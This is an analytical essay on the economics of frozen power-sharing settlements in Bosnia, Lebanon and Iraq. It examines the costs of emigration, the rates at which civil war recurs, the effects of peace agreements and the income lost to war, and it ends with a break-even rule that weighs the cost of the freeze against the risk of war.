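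Stated intentions are a poor guide to how many people will leave. Only 13.5 percent of the sample expected to leave within a year and had looked into life abroad, and only 4 percent had made preparations such as applying for a work permit. Soldo and colleagues estimate from the survey that 269,000 young people had thought about leaving and 23,000 had prepared. Even if everyone in Bosnia's yearly net outflow of about 25,000 were in this age group, fewer than one in ten of those who had thought about leaving would go in a given year. The reported margin of error for the 23,000 is about 700 either way, but it should be at least 3,100 because only 201 people in the sample had prepared.

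### The €1.5 billion headline

The Westminster Foundation commissioned its 2021 study from a Serbian think tank, the Institute for Development and Innovation, which estimated what emigration costs in schooling and lost output. By 2018 it had cost about €28,900 in public, household and donor money to educate a Bosnian from primary school to the end of a degree. The average employee outside farming and real estate added €16,319 of value a year, which the institute raised to €21,069 to allow for lost spending and taxes.

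Jakupović (2020), in *Field*, reported from the study's launch that Bosnia loses €1.5 billion a year. That figure seems to be the sum of the highest estimate for schooling, €806 million, and the lost output, €710 million. Adding the two double-counts, because people's output depends partly on their schooling. EUobserver's *Youth migration 'costing West Balkans up to €5.5bn a year'* also double-counts by combining lost output with the €2.46 billion for schooling in the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Retaining its most valuable resource*.

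Two other choices raise the Bosnian total. The €806 million estimate is based on the assumption that half of those who leave have degrees, but the World Bank finds that only about one in five Bosnian emigrants does, much the same share as among those who stay. The estimate also includes all 36,800 yearly departures without subtracting 18,600 returns. With net departures and the education levels in the 2013 census, the schooling cost falls to about €320 million.

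The output figure is calculated as if every working-age emigrant would have had a job at home. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy concedes that many would not, and calls the result a loss of potential output. In 2015 only 41 percent of men and 23 percent of women in Bosnia were employed.

*What Is Corruption Costing Us in BiH* builds on these numbers and treats emigration as a cost of corruption. It estimates that Bosnia lost 9.96 billion KM of education spending through emigration between 2014 and 2019, or about €850 million a year. Only 10 percent of people in the 2021 survey who wanted to leave gave corruption as their main reason, so most of that loss has other causes.

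### One graduate, step by step

Take a Bosnian who graduated in 2018 and left at once for good. The €28,900 for schooling was already spent, and staying would not have brought it back. Much of the €16,319 of yearly output would have gone to the graduate as pay. What other Bosnians lose is mainly the taxes and pension contributions, minus the public services the graduate would have used and the money that he or she sends home. If $p$ is the chance of having a job at home, $\tau$ the yearly taxes and contributions of someone with a job, $s$ the cost of services and $r$ the remittances, the loss over 40 years at a discount rate of 4 percent is

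$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{40}\frac{p\,\tau-s-r}{1.04^{\,t}}\approx 19.8\,(p\,\tau-s-r).$$

Dividing the institute's estimate of €143.2 million in lost taxes by about 33,700 working-age leavers gives $\tau$ = €4,250. Bosnia received €1,379 million in remittances in 2018 from about 1.65 million emigrants, so $r$ is about €834. The World Bank's figures for graduates suggest $p$ = 0.63. There is no good source for $s$, so €1,000 is an assumption for a healthy adult who has finished school.

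| Chance of a job at home | Loss to the treasury | Remittances | Net loss to those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | €64,300 | €16,500 | €47,800 |
| 63 percent | €33,200 | €16,500 | €16,700 |
| None | −€19,800 | €16,500 | −€36,300 |

A departure leaves those who stay worse off on balance only if the person leaving would have had a more than 43 percent chance of a job in Bosnia. That chance has risen as unemployment fell from above 30 percent in 2005 to 14 percent in 2022, so a departure probably costs Bosnia more now than it did then. In a 2021 survey, 38 percent of firms could not fill vacancies for lack of suitable workers, and half blamed emigration. If that means half of the firms with unfilled vacancies, it is about a fifth of all firms, but the summary of the World Bank's report gives the share as close to half of all firms.

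The result depends heavily on the graduate's pay. If a graduate who earned and paid in twice the average left, it would cost those who stay about €70,000 instead of €16,700. The calculation also leaves out any help the graduate would have given less experienced colleagues, which matters most for doctors and engineers. The loss would be smaller if someone else took the job, and Bosnia also saves money because it will not have to pay the graduate a full pension.

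Many emigrants come back, with one return for every two departures, which reduces the loss. A graduate who returned after five years would cost about €3,800, or less if they brought home skills or savings. This rate of return can be consistent with the World Bank's finding that five in six Bosnian emigrants stay abroad for at least ten years, because that finding describes the people who were abroad in 2015, who included many refugees from the 1990s and few of the workers who come and go.

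Pensions are where the loss of taxpayers shows first. The economist Zoran Pavlović told Federalna that Bosnia once had about 1.5 workers per pensioner and now has close to one. When today's workers pay for today's pensions, a contribution rate $c$ can finance an average pension of

$$\text{pension}=c\times\text{wage}\times\frac{\text{workers}}{\text{pensioners}}.$$

A fall from 1.5 to 1 contributors per pensioner cuts the pension the system can afford by a third, unless the government raises contributions or uses other taxes. Ageing would have caused part of that fall even if nobody had left.

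### When skilled emigration helps

The IMF's 2016 paper *Emigration and Its Economic Impact on Eastern Europe*, led by Ruben Atoyan, estimated that without emigration, cumulative growth in the region between 1995 and 2012 would have been 7 percentage points higher on average. In an economy that grew by 80 percent over the period, output would have ended about 4 percent higher. The loss per person was smaller because more people would have shared that output, but the paper concludes that emigration also slowed the region's catching up with Western incomes. The estimate depends on comparing countries that differ in many other ways, and poor growth also makes people leave.

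Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain*, review studies that deal better with this problem, many of which use sudden changes in foreign visa rules. The debate had long relied on anecdotes and simple associations, as one co-author explains in the World Bank's *How does high-skilled emigration affect countries of origin*. The review finds that skilled emigration can raise the number of skilled people at home. When the United States made more visas available to nurses, for example, many more students in the Philippines trained as nurses because they hoped to emigrate. For each nurse who left, about nine more qualified, an increase that a count of departures would have missed.

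This works only if schools can expand and most of the extra trainees stay. Bosnia meets these conditions less well than the Philippines. Its emigrants mostly take low- and middle-skilled jobs, and among those with degrees, 44 percent of men and 36 percent of women are overqualified for their work. A degree also raises a man's chance of having a job less abroad than at home. Among Bosnian men in OECD countries, 85 percent of the highly educated and 62 percent of the least educated had jobs in 2015, compared with 62 and 26 percent in Bosnia. People who expect to build houses in Slovenia have little reason to go to university, though the prospect of a nursing job in Germany may be a good reason to train as a nurse.

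Lebanon's education system has long prepared people for careers abroad, but older cross-country research by Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport suggested that countries tend to be worse off once more than about a fifth of their graduates leave. In 2000, Lebanon's share was already nearly twice that.

### Does emigration keep the settlement frozen?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that easy exit can weaken complaint by removing those who would complain loudest. Applied to Bosnia, this would mean that departures for Munich protect the parties in Sarajevo and Banja Luka. Remittances could strengthen this effect by paying for things the state fails to provide. They also raise tax revenue. If families spent all of the €1,379 million in remittances on goods that carry Bosnia's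 17 percent value added tax, the governments would collect about €200 million of it.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Italy. In *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* (2017), Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri studied the surge in young Italians emigrating after the 2008 financial crisis. They found that places that lost more people ended up with fewer young and educated local politicians, lower turnout and more votes for established parties. Faisal Ahmed's *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012) found that aid and remittances together help authoritarian governments stay in power, partly by freeing money for patronage.

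But emigration has also led to political change at home. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz, in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), found that Swedish districts that sent more people to America in the nineteenth century later had stronger unions and more left-wing voters. Workers who could leave had more bargaining power. In Moldova, Toman Barsbai and colleagues (2017) found that communities with more emigrants in Western Europe turned against the ruling Communists. *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, argues that skilled emigrants pass political norms back home and strengthen institutions there.

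The 2021 Bosnian survey gives only weak evidence that reformers are the ones who leave. On an index of political and civic engagement from 0 to 1, would-be leavers averaged 0.19 and the others 0.17. If a tenth of all young people left, all of them would-be leavers, the average among those remaining would fall by less than 1 percent. But an average can hide the loss of a few gifted organisers, and people who sign petitions or volunteer don't necessarily want a new constitution.

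It is also unclear how many Bosnians could be pacified by remittances. In a household survey cited by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, one household in twenty received money from abroad, and it made up about a third of those households' income. Remittances would then be less than 2 percent of all household income, far below the 8 percent of GDP recorded in the balance of payments. Either many families do not report the money in surveys, or it reaches fewer people than its total suggests.

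Protests fit the theory only loosely. Bosnia's largest recent protests came in February 2014, before work abroad became much easier to find, but thousands also marched in Banja Luka in 2018 over the unexplained death of a student. Iraq, where leaving is hardest, had mass protests in 2019, but so did Lebanon, where many people could leave.

Emigrants can also keep voting. In Lebanon's 2022 election, candidates from the protest movement did better among voters abroad than at home. The electoral law was due to limit emigrants to six seats of their own at the next election. Hezbollah and its ally Amal have resisted letting emigrants vote in their home districts again, while some Christian parties favor it because they also do well abroad.

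Emigration may slow reform a little in Bosnia, but it is unlikely to be a main cause of the freeze. Even if everyone came home, the parties that hold the vetoes would still have to agree to any change, and the returning voters would be divided among the same three party systems.

### Whose loss?

These estimates leave out the emigrants' own gains, which are usually large. In 2015, 77 percent of Bosnian men and 63 percent of Bosnian women in OECD countries had jobs, far higher shares than in Bosnia. The average take-home wage in Bosnia was €449 a month in 2018. If moving to Germany triples an average earner's purchasing power, the gain is about €10,800 a year, or more than €210,000 over 40 years, discounted as before. Graduates who are overqualified for their jobs abroad gain less, but even a tenth of that sum would exceed the €16,700 that their departure costs others.

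The €16,700 is the relevant figure for Bosnia's finance minister, who has to pay pensions from the taxes of those who remain. But emigration looks like one of the country's better investments if we count the welfare of everyone born in Bosnia, including those who left.

Neither figure quite measures what the emigrants themselves lose because of the freeze. They are better off than if they had stayed in Bosnia as it is, but some would have preferred to stay in a country that worked. Young people in the 2021 survey named family and friends as a main reason to stay, along with better living standards and more secure jobs. Someone who leaves because of the settlement therefore gives up living near family and friends, a loss that wage comparisons leave out and whose value in money nobody has tried to estimate.

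## Estimating the risk and the cost of renewed war

After a civil war, the risk of another is perhaps 6 percent a year for the first five years of peace and between 1 and 2 percent a year after that. Violence usually falls in the months after a power-sharing agreement, but nobody has tested whether a settlement has to stay frozen to keep the peace. The average civil war lowers income per head by roughly 9 to 18 percent while it lasts, although the wars in Bosnia and Lebanon lowered it far more.

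### How often war returns

War hazard is the probability that war breaks out in a given year, if it has not already done so. If the hazard in year $t$ of the peace is $h_t$, the chance that peace lasts $T$ years is

$$S_T=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

If the hazard $h$ is the same every year, then $S_T=(1-h)^T$, so the formula $h=1-S_T^{1/T}$ converts a published recurrence rate into a yearly hazard.

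The most famous estimate of recurrence, by the economist Paul Collier and his colleagues, is that nearly half of countries return to war within five years. This figure appeared in the preparatory work for the United Nations Peacebuilding Commission. Four years later the same researchers cut their estimate to 20.6 percent over four years. *What's in a Figure?* (Suhrke and Samset 2007) traces how the first number became conventional wisdom and reports that 13 of 49 countries returned to war within five years, while about half did not within 40 years.

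| Claim | Share back at war | Equivalent yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Early figure | 50% in 5 years | 12.9% |
| Suhrke and Samset, short run | 27% in 5 years | 6.0% |
| Collier's revised figure | 20.6% in 4 years | 5.6% |
| Suhrke and Samset, long run | About 50% in 40 years | 1.7% |

The second and third rows agree closely once they are in the same unit. The last row is much lower because the danger is concentrated in the early years. If 73 percent of countries are still at peace after five years and 50 percent after 40, the average hazard in the 35 years between is

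$$1-\left(\frac{0.50}{0.735}\right)^{1/35}\approx 1.1\%.$$

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since many of the wars ended too recently for there to be 40 years of data on the peace that followed.

The average risk of renewed war among countries still at peace can fall over time even if no country becomes safer. Suppose half of all countries have a constant risk of 12 percent a year and the other half 1 percent. The average starts at 6.5 percent. After 20 years most of the high-risk countries have gone back to war, and the average among those still at peace is about 2 percent. Bosnia's long peace could mean that the settlement has made the country safer, or that Bosnia was one of the safer cases from the start.

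### Why the published rates differ

Other studies give much higher rates. Walter (2012), in *Conflict Relapse and the Sustainability of Post-Conflict Peace*, reports that 57 percent of countries with one civil war had another between 1945 and 2009. DFID's *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a report for Britain's former aid ministry, counts 59 relapses among 105 countries between 1945 and 2013, or 56 percent. These rates have no fixed follow-up period, so a country whose war ended in 1950 had six decades in which to relapse, while one whose war ended in 2010 had three years. If the average follow-up was 30 years, 57 percent corresponds to a hazard of 2.8 percent a year, not far from the figures above.

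The estimated rate of recurrence also depends on what is counted. *Conflict Recurrence* (Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers 2016), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that of 259 armed conflicts, 159 recurred and 100 involved a new group or a new issue. Because these numbers add up to the total, the 259 are probably episodes of fighting, some of them in the same long-running conflict. If so, a few conflicts that recur repeatedly could push the rate above 60 percent even if most never recur. *How Should We Understand Patterns of Recurring Conflict?* (Jarland, Nygård and colleagues 2020), from the same institute, finds that about half of all episodes recurred, but only about 35 percent of the pairs of opponents fought each other again.

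Researchers also have to decide when a war has stopped. PRIO requires a full calendar year without any violent event linked to the conflict. The more common rule counts a conflict as active only in years with at least 25 deaths. Under that rule, a year with 20 deaths counts as peace and the next year that reaches 25 counts as a new war, whereas PRIO treats the whole period as one episode. But PRIO's rule also counts small clashes after a quiet year as a recurrence, so it can raise or lower the measured rate of recurrence.

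The choice of which conflicts to count as civil wars can change a study's conclusions. Nicholas Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl repeated several published studies with their own list of civil wars, and many of the original results weakened or reversed, according to PIC Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

Researchers must also choose a statistical method. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) explains that they can study either whether each country's peace broke down or how long it lasted. The second approach, survival analysis, suits power-sharing better because it uses data from countries, such as Bosnia, whose peace has not ended. If the risk of war is constant over time, the estimated yearly risk is the number of new wars divided by the total number of years at peace.

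In Lebanon, that estimate depends heavily on the definition of war. The country has had about 68 years without a full civil war since 1943 (32 before April 1975 and 36 since 1990). Counting only the war that began in 1975 gives a hazard of 1.5 percent a year. Adding the limited conflict of 1958 raises it to 2.9 percent, and also adding the fighting in Beirut in May 2008 raises it to 4.4 percent. Even the lowest estimate is very uncertain, because one war in 68 years is compatible with a true hazard anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percent.

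Bosnia's 31 years without a war are also weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If the risk of war were 2 percent a year, the chance of going 31 years without one would be 53 percent, and at 5 percent a year it would still be 20 percent. Iraq has had less than nine years since its government declared victory over Islamic State, which is too short a period to infer much about the risk there.

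Walter (2004), in *Does Conflict Beget Conflict?*, argues that whether war recurs depends less on how the last one was fought than on whether ordinary people now have reason to join a rebel group. If so, the risk in Bosnia may be lower than the average for postwar countries, because the population is ageing and a young man with few prospects in Prijedor can take a job in Slovenia. Emigration shrinks Bosnia's tax base, but it may also remove potential recruits.

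### The fall in violence after an agreement

*Building bridges to peace* (2024), by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, is the largest recent study of power-sharing and violence. The database they use covers 1989 to 2020 and contains more than 440 peace agreements with some form of power-sharing. Of these, 73 are comprehensive, meaning that parties already in talks settled the main issues of the conflict. Mueller and Rauh conclude that violence falls immediately after an agreement and that the effect grows over time.

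The working-paper abstract of *Building Bridges to Peace* (2024), the source of the figures people usually quote, reports that after an agreement the occurrence of violence fell by an average of 8 percent and its intensity by 18 percent. After comprehensive agreements, the falls were 10 and 30 percent. All four figures are relative to the level before the agreement, so the 8 percent fall is about 5 percentage points. The share of months in which somebody died in political violence fell from roughly 63 percent to about 58 percent.

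The 18 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of deaths (plus one, so that months without deaths can be included). A coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to a proportional change of $e^{\beta}-1$. Rounding the coefficient to −0.2 gives 18 percent, but the unrounded −0.221 gives 20 percent. These estimates compare the six months before an agreement with the six months after. Over 18 months, neither effect is statistically significant for agreements in general, though both persist after comprehensive ones.

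A simple before-and-after comparison has two opposing biases. Governments and rebels sign agreements when violence is severe, so countries with agreements look more violent than countries without them. But severe violence often subsides by itself, and exhausted fighters may sign because they were about to stop anyway, in which case the comparison would overstate the agreement's effect.

In a draft from April 2023, Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, deal with this by matching on risk. For every month, a computer model forecasts violence over the next year, using only what was known at the time about past fighting. Agreements are almost unknown at average levels of risk. In the riskiest months, the chance of one within the next three months is about 6 percent. Mueller and Rauh then draw comparison months from countries that signed nothing, in such a way that the forecasts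 in the two groups have the same distribution. If $V^A$ is violence in the countries with agreements and $V^C$ is violence in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

$$(V^A_{\text{after}}-V^A_{\text{before}})-(V^C_{\text{after}}-V^C_{\text{before}}).$$

| Agreements and window | Months with any death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All, 6 months | −2 points (not significant) | −13% (not significant) |
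| All, 12 months | −9 points (weak) | −29% (weak) |
| All, 18 months | −12 points (weak) | −35% (weak) |
| Comprehensive, 6 months | −7 points (weak) | −33% |
| Comprehensive, 12 months | −14 points | −52% |
| Comprehensive, 18 months | −14 points | −59% |

The changes in occurrence here are in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with the 8 and 10 percent figures. Before comprehensive agreements, about 70 percent of months had at least one death, so a fall of 14 points is a drop of about 20 percent. The numbers in the draft's introduction are larger, at 20 points and 60 percent, because they describe the effect near the end of a 12-month window rather than the average over it.

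Matching makes the result more believable. Mueller and Rauh also find no clear sign that violence was already falling before the agreements, and a second forecast, based on millions of news articles, did not predict the improvement. But news articles may not reveal that commanders have privately decided to stop fighting. The estimate also includes the effect of whatever came with the agreement, such as aid or foreign troops. The draft uses only 71 of the 440 agreements in the 12-month comparison and 47 in the 18-month one, to keep one agreement's aftermath from overlapping with the run-up to the next.

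None of these numbers measures a fall in the risk of war. A country where people die in political violence in half of all months is still very violent, and almost nine in ten agreements did not stop the violence completely. The study also follows each agreement for at most 18 months, while Dayton, Taif and muhasasa have lasted for decades.

### Which kind of power-sharing helps

In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when a settlement combined more kinds of power-sharing, which they classed as political, territorial, military and economic. They reason that each kind addresses a different fear, since a group with cabinet seats may still worry about the army. But parties that can agree on all four kinds may already have been more willing to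 make peace.

*Powersharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), by Scott Gates, Benjamin Graham and colleagues, used worldwide data from 1975 onwards and reached a different conclusion. Like the study of democratic survival by Graham, Miller and Strøm, it separates guaranteed inclusion, regional autonomy and limits on those in power. Only the limits, which here include protection for religious minorities, were clearly associated with less civil war. Gates, Graham and colleagues suggest that limits protect ordinary people, who then have less reason to join a rebellion, while cabinet seats mainly benefit leaders. If they are right, the guaranteed offices in Bosnia and Lebanon are not the part of each settlement that does most to keep the peace.

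Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig put more weight on inclusion in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022). In their account, the most important factor is whether groups hold power in practice, whatever the constitution says. They also argue that simple comparisons understate the benefit of inclusion, because governments tend to bring in the groups they fear most. *Power Sharing*, an article on institutions and behaviour, begins by noting that researchers still dispute whether formal rules prevent large-scale violence.

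The best design for isolating the effect of power-sharing on violence comes from a much smaller setting, the 26 district councils of Northern Ireland from 1973 to 2001. In *Can Power-sharing Foster Peace?*, Mueller and Rohner (2017) count a council as sharing power when its chairman and vice-chairman come from different sides of the sectarian divide. Moderate places may both share power and avoid violence, so Mueller and Rohner compare councils where one side narrowly won a majority with councils where it narrowly missed one. The two groups should be alike except that the second has more need of a coalition. They conclude that sharing power reduced violence. But a district council controls much less than a government does, and the British army was present throughout.

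Foreign troops may also account for some of the peace that observers credit to power-sharing. DFID's report finds that negotiated settlements break down more often than military victories, but less often when UN peacekeepers support them. Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers find that agreements backed by peacekeepers are much more likely to hold, but that lasting peace also requires addressing the grievances. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia after Dayton, and a small European force is still there. A study of Bosnia alone could not separate the effect of the troops from that of the vetoes.

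### Wars that began under power-sharing

War has broken out in all three countries while some form of power-sharing was in place. Lebanon had divided its offices by sect for 32 years when civil war began in 1975. In Bosnia, the main Muslim, Serb and Croat parties governed in coalition after the 1990 elections, sharing out the posts and sitting together in a collective presidency. The coalition broke up over independence from Yugoslavia, and war followed in April 1992.

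Power-sharing did not prevent the war in Lebanon, but it may not have caused it either. Palestinian armed groups had moved their main base there from Jordan after 1970, Israel and several Arab states were involved, and the Lebanese army was too weak and divided to act. The division of power still contributed, because Christians held more than half the parliamentary seats although by 1975 most observers believed that Muslims were the majority. In February 1976, ten months into the war, President Suleiman Frangieh proposed an equal split, which the Taif agreement adopted 13 years later. An earlier revision might not have prevented the war, but it would have removed one of the grievances that leaders used to mobilise their followers.

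In Iraq, violence escalated soon after power-sharing began. Mueller and Rauh treat Iraq as a failure and point out that the Sunni insurgents were not part of the deal. Most Sunni Arabs had boycotted the election of January 2005, and the constitution passed that October over their opposition. On that reading, the settlement shared power too narrowly. But muhasasa also gave ministries to parties with militias. Units of the Interior Ministry, then under a Shia Islamist party, took part in the sectarian killings of 2005 and 2006.

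The war of 2014–2017 in Iraq can also be read both ways. Nuri al-Maliki had gathered power in his own office and driven out leading Sunni politicians, so by 2014 Iraq had less power-sharing in practice than the distribution of posts suggested. When Islamic State attacked Mosul, the much larger Iraqi army collapsed within days. Later that year the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, said he had found 50,000 nonexistent soldiers on the payroll. If the parties' control of public jobs weakened the army in this way, then patronage harms security as well as services, and a frozen settlement can raise the risk of war in one way while lowering it in others. However, an army can be corrupt without muhasasa, and Islamic State had also gained experience and weapons in Syria.

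These cases disprove the claim that power-sharing always prevents war, but they can't show that it fails on average, because countries adopt it when they are already in danger of war.

### Does a settlement have to stay frozen?

None of the studies above shows that freezing a power-sharing arrangement lowers the risk of renewed war. Most of the evidence comes from arrangements that were changing. More than half of Mueller and Rauh's 440 agreements were replaced within ten months, and the councils in Northern Ireland moved in and out of power-sharing. Hartzell and Hoddie record what a settlement contained when the parties made it, so their data cannot show whether revising it later would have restarted the war. The practices that Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig emphasise could continue under different rules.

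The theoretical case depends on why power-sharing works. Mueller and Rauh describe two possibilities. In the first, each group accepts the settlement because its share of office roughly matches what it could hope to gain by fighting. The shares then have to change when the groups' strength changes, and a settlement that cannot adjust becomes more dangerous with time. Lebanon before 1975 fits this account fairly well.

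The second possibility is the best argument for the freeze. A group that gives up its weapons becomes weaker, and its opponents may then break their promises. The political scientist James Fearon identified this in 1995 as a reason wars break out even when a compromise would suit everyone. A guarantee solves the problem only if the stronger side can't cancel it later. If Bosniaks could abolish the Serb veto by a simple majority, the veto wouldn't reassure Serbs, and an attempt to abolish it might start a conflict.

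Even on this view, only the protection has to be hard to remove. Constraints such as courts can protect a group without reserving an office for it, and Gates, Graham and colleagues found that constraints had the better record. Switzerland shows that stable shares can also rest on convention. Mueller and Rohner describe how its main parties kept a fixed division of the seven seats in government from 1959 to 2003, regardless of election results. The parties changed the division in 2003 without any violence, but the last Swiss civil war had been in 1847, so they had much less to fear than parties in Sarajevo.

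Bosnia provides a small test of whether changing a settlement leads to renewed war. For ten years after the war, the two entities kept separate armies, surely among the most sensitive parts of the settlement. In 2005 their parliaments agreed to merge them into a single force under the central state. The merger took effect in January 2006, and no fighting followed. Serb leaders consented under heavy pressure from NATO and the High Representative, so the case is reassuring about negotiated reform but is weak evidence about reform against a group's will.

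To settle the question, researchers would need to know how much a reform would change the risk of renewed war. Nobody has estimated this for any of the three countries or for settlements in general.

### What a civil war does to income

*The Economic Costs of Civil War* (Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda, 2014) applies synthetic control, the method that Salti used for Lebanon, to 20 countries that had civil wars. It estimates that income per head during the wars was on average 17.5 percent lower than it would have been without war.

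The authors call this an average annual loss, which is easy to misread as a fall of 17.5 percent every year. Over the average war of 9.5 years, that would destroy 84 percent of income. What they measured is the average distance between actual and counterfactual income. Over the whole war it adds up to

$$0.175\times 9.5\approx 1.7$$

years of income. The average also owes a lot to two state collapses, Liberia (74 percent) and Somalia (52 percent). Without them it is 12.5 percent, and the median of all 20 countries is 14 percent. At the other end, the Republic of Congo lost 0.4 percent and Turkey 1.6 percent. Most of the fighting in Turkey was in the Kurdish southeast, and no loss is visible in the national figures until 1997.

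Bove, Elia and Smith (2017), in *On the heterogeneous consequences of civil war*, used a similar method on 27 countries and found an average loss of 9.1 percent. The effect was negative in 17 countries, significantly so in 12, and significantly positive in four. The country estimates have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the average loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percent, even if each estimate were exact.

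About half of the difference between 17.5 and 9.1 percent comes from the choice of countries. Bove and colleagues include Spain and the United Kingdom, where the Basque and Irish conflicts were small relative to the national economy. For the countries that appear in both studies, the average is 17.2 percent in Costalli and colleagues and 12.8 percent in Bove and colleagues, and the remaining gap must come from method. Both studies match on income, but Costalli and colleagues also match on investment, trade, population growth and schooling.

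The positive effects are hard to interpret as real benefits of war. Papua New Guinea did significantly better than its synthetic counterpart after 1992, but it began exporting oil that year. Bove and colleagues also ran a second analysis that follows all the countries together over time, and its estimates range from −33 percent in Sierra Leone to +32 percent in Nicaragua and Egypt. Costalli and colleagues instead estimate a 22 percent loss for Nicaragua. The disagreement was even wider in an earlier version of the work by Bove and colleagues. *The relationship between panel and synthetic control estimators* (Bove, Elia and Smith, 2014) put the effect in Liberia at +30 percent, while Costalli and colleagues estimate a 74 percent loss. An estimate for any single country deserves little trust when two methods disagree about whether the Liberian war made people poorer.

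How the loss changes over time is also uncertain. The 2014 version estimated that civil war lowers growth by 2.3 percentage points a year in the country studies and by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the combined analysis. Over ten years, these reductions would leave income about 21 or 11 percent lower. The 2017 article dropped the growth estimates. Neither article settles how much income a country recovers when the fighting stops, and Costalli and colleagues count only the war years. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, whose results Bove and colleagues review, found that income falls by about 6 percent immediately and recovers almost half of that loss after about six years. Their estimate of the long-run effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

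Neither sample includes Bosnia, Lebanon or Iraq. Bosnia had no record as an independent economy before its war, and Costalli and colleagues exclude countries that had an international war in the preceding five years, which would rule out Iraq. The three countries' losses were probably much larger than the average, since Lebanon and Sarajevo each lost half or more of their income. The 38 percent loss across the Yugoslav regions includes much that war did not cause. A repeat of Lebanon's or Bosnia's war would probably cause a loss two or three times the average of 17.5 percent. A few weeks of fighting like that of May 2008 in Beirut might not show up in the yearly figures.

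### Deaths, displacement and trust

Income per head does not measure loss of life. If a war killed 2 percent of the population and destroyed 2 percent of output, income per head would not change.

| War | Deaths | Share of population | People displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | About 100,000 | 2% | About 2.2 million |
| Lebanon, 1975–90 | 70,000–144,000 | 3–5% | About 800,000 inside the country |
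| Iraq, 2006–08 | At least 66,000 civilians | 0.2% | About 1.6 million inside the country, up to 2 million abroad |
| Iraq, 2014–17 | At least 67,000 civilians | 0.2% | About 6 million |

The Bosnian count is the most reliable, because researchers in Sarajevo and at the war crimes tribunal in The Hague compiled lists of names. For Lebanon, the higher figure comes from the police and the lower one from the researchers Boutros Labaki and Khalil Abou Rjeily. The Iraqi figures include only deaths that Iraq Body Count could document, so the true numbers are higher, though it is unclear by how much. One household survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths from the invasion to mid-2006, and another estimated about 600,000 for the same period.

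The war in Bosnia forced half the population to leave home, which helps explain why many people there accept a slow and expensive government in exchange for peace. The Iraqi wars killed a smaller share of the population than the Bosnian war did, but the war against Islamic State displaced about one Iraqi in six.

War may also damage trust, which could slow an economy for a generation. Costalli and colleagues argue that fighting makes people wary of dealing with other ethnic groups, and that this does most harm where much trade crosses ethnic lines. In their data, war costs more in countries with higher ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups. If $s_i$ is the share of group $i$, this is

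$$1-\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Bosnia's fractionalisation score, based on population shares from the 1991 census, is almost 0.7, which is high. But fractionalisation may be a proxy for other things, such as weak government, and the study does not measure trust or trade between groups during the wars.

Direct studies of trust give mixed results. Costalli and colleagues review studies which found that people in the more violent parts of Uganda trusted others less afterwards, and that victims of Kenya's 2007 election violence lost trust in other groups but not in their own. But in Sierra Leone, the people most affected by the war became more active in their communities. These findings may be consistent if war strengthens ties within groups and weakens those between them. An experiment in Bosnia suggests that the damage to trust there was limited. Sam Whitt and Rick Wilson asked several hundred people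 to divide money with an anonymous stranger whose ethnicity they could infer. People gave somewhat more to their own group, but most also treated members of the other groups fairly.

War also raises the risk of more war. Hegre, Nygård and Ræder (2017), in *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap*, distinguish four ways this happens: fighting makes a conflict more likely to continue, return after a pause, grow more intense or spread to neighbours. They argue that earlier studies underestimated the combined effect. The rates from Suhrke and Samset give a rough idea of its size for a country long at peace. With a hazard of 1.1 percent a year, the country has about a 5 percent chance of a war in the next five years. If it has a war and then makes peace, the chance of another within five years is about 27 percent, so the full cost of the first war should include roughly a fifth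 of the cost of a second.

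## Weighing slow losses against the risk of war

Keeping a power-sharing settlement frozen makes economic sense only if reform would raise the risk of war enough to outweigh the income lost to the freeze. On the figures available, the risk would have to rise by at least 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points a year. Nobody knows how much reform would raise it, and if stagnation itself makes war more likely, the freeze can be the more dangerous choice. More Bosnians support the Dayton Agreement than oppose it, although most have little trust in the institutions it created.

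### The break-even rule

Let $L$ be the income that the freeze costs each year, as a share of GDP, and let $C$ be the total cost of a war, in years of GDP. Reform would end the yearly loss but might raise the yearly war hazard from $p_{\text{frozen}}$ to $p_{\text{reform}}$. If a war costs 3.5 years of GDP, each extra percentage point of hazard has an expected cost of 3.5 percent of GDP a year. Freezing is therefore worth its price only if

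$$L<(p_{\text{reform}}-p_{\text{frozen}})\times C.$$

The break-even hazard, $L/C$, is the rise in yearly war risk at which the two costs are equal. If reform would raise the risk by less than that, reform is the better choice.

$C$ is the share of income that a war destroys multiplied by the number of years the loss lasts. The average civil war loss of 17.5 percent, over 20 years, gives 3.5 years of GDP. The 38 percent loss in the former Yugoslavia, over 25 years, gives 9.5 years. The two available figures for $L$, Salti's 5 percent and the World Bank's 9 percent, are both for Lebanon.

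| Yearly loss from the freeze | War costs 3.5 years of GDP | War costs 9.5 years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of GDP | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 9% of GDP | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |

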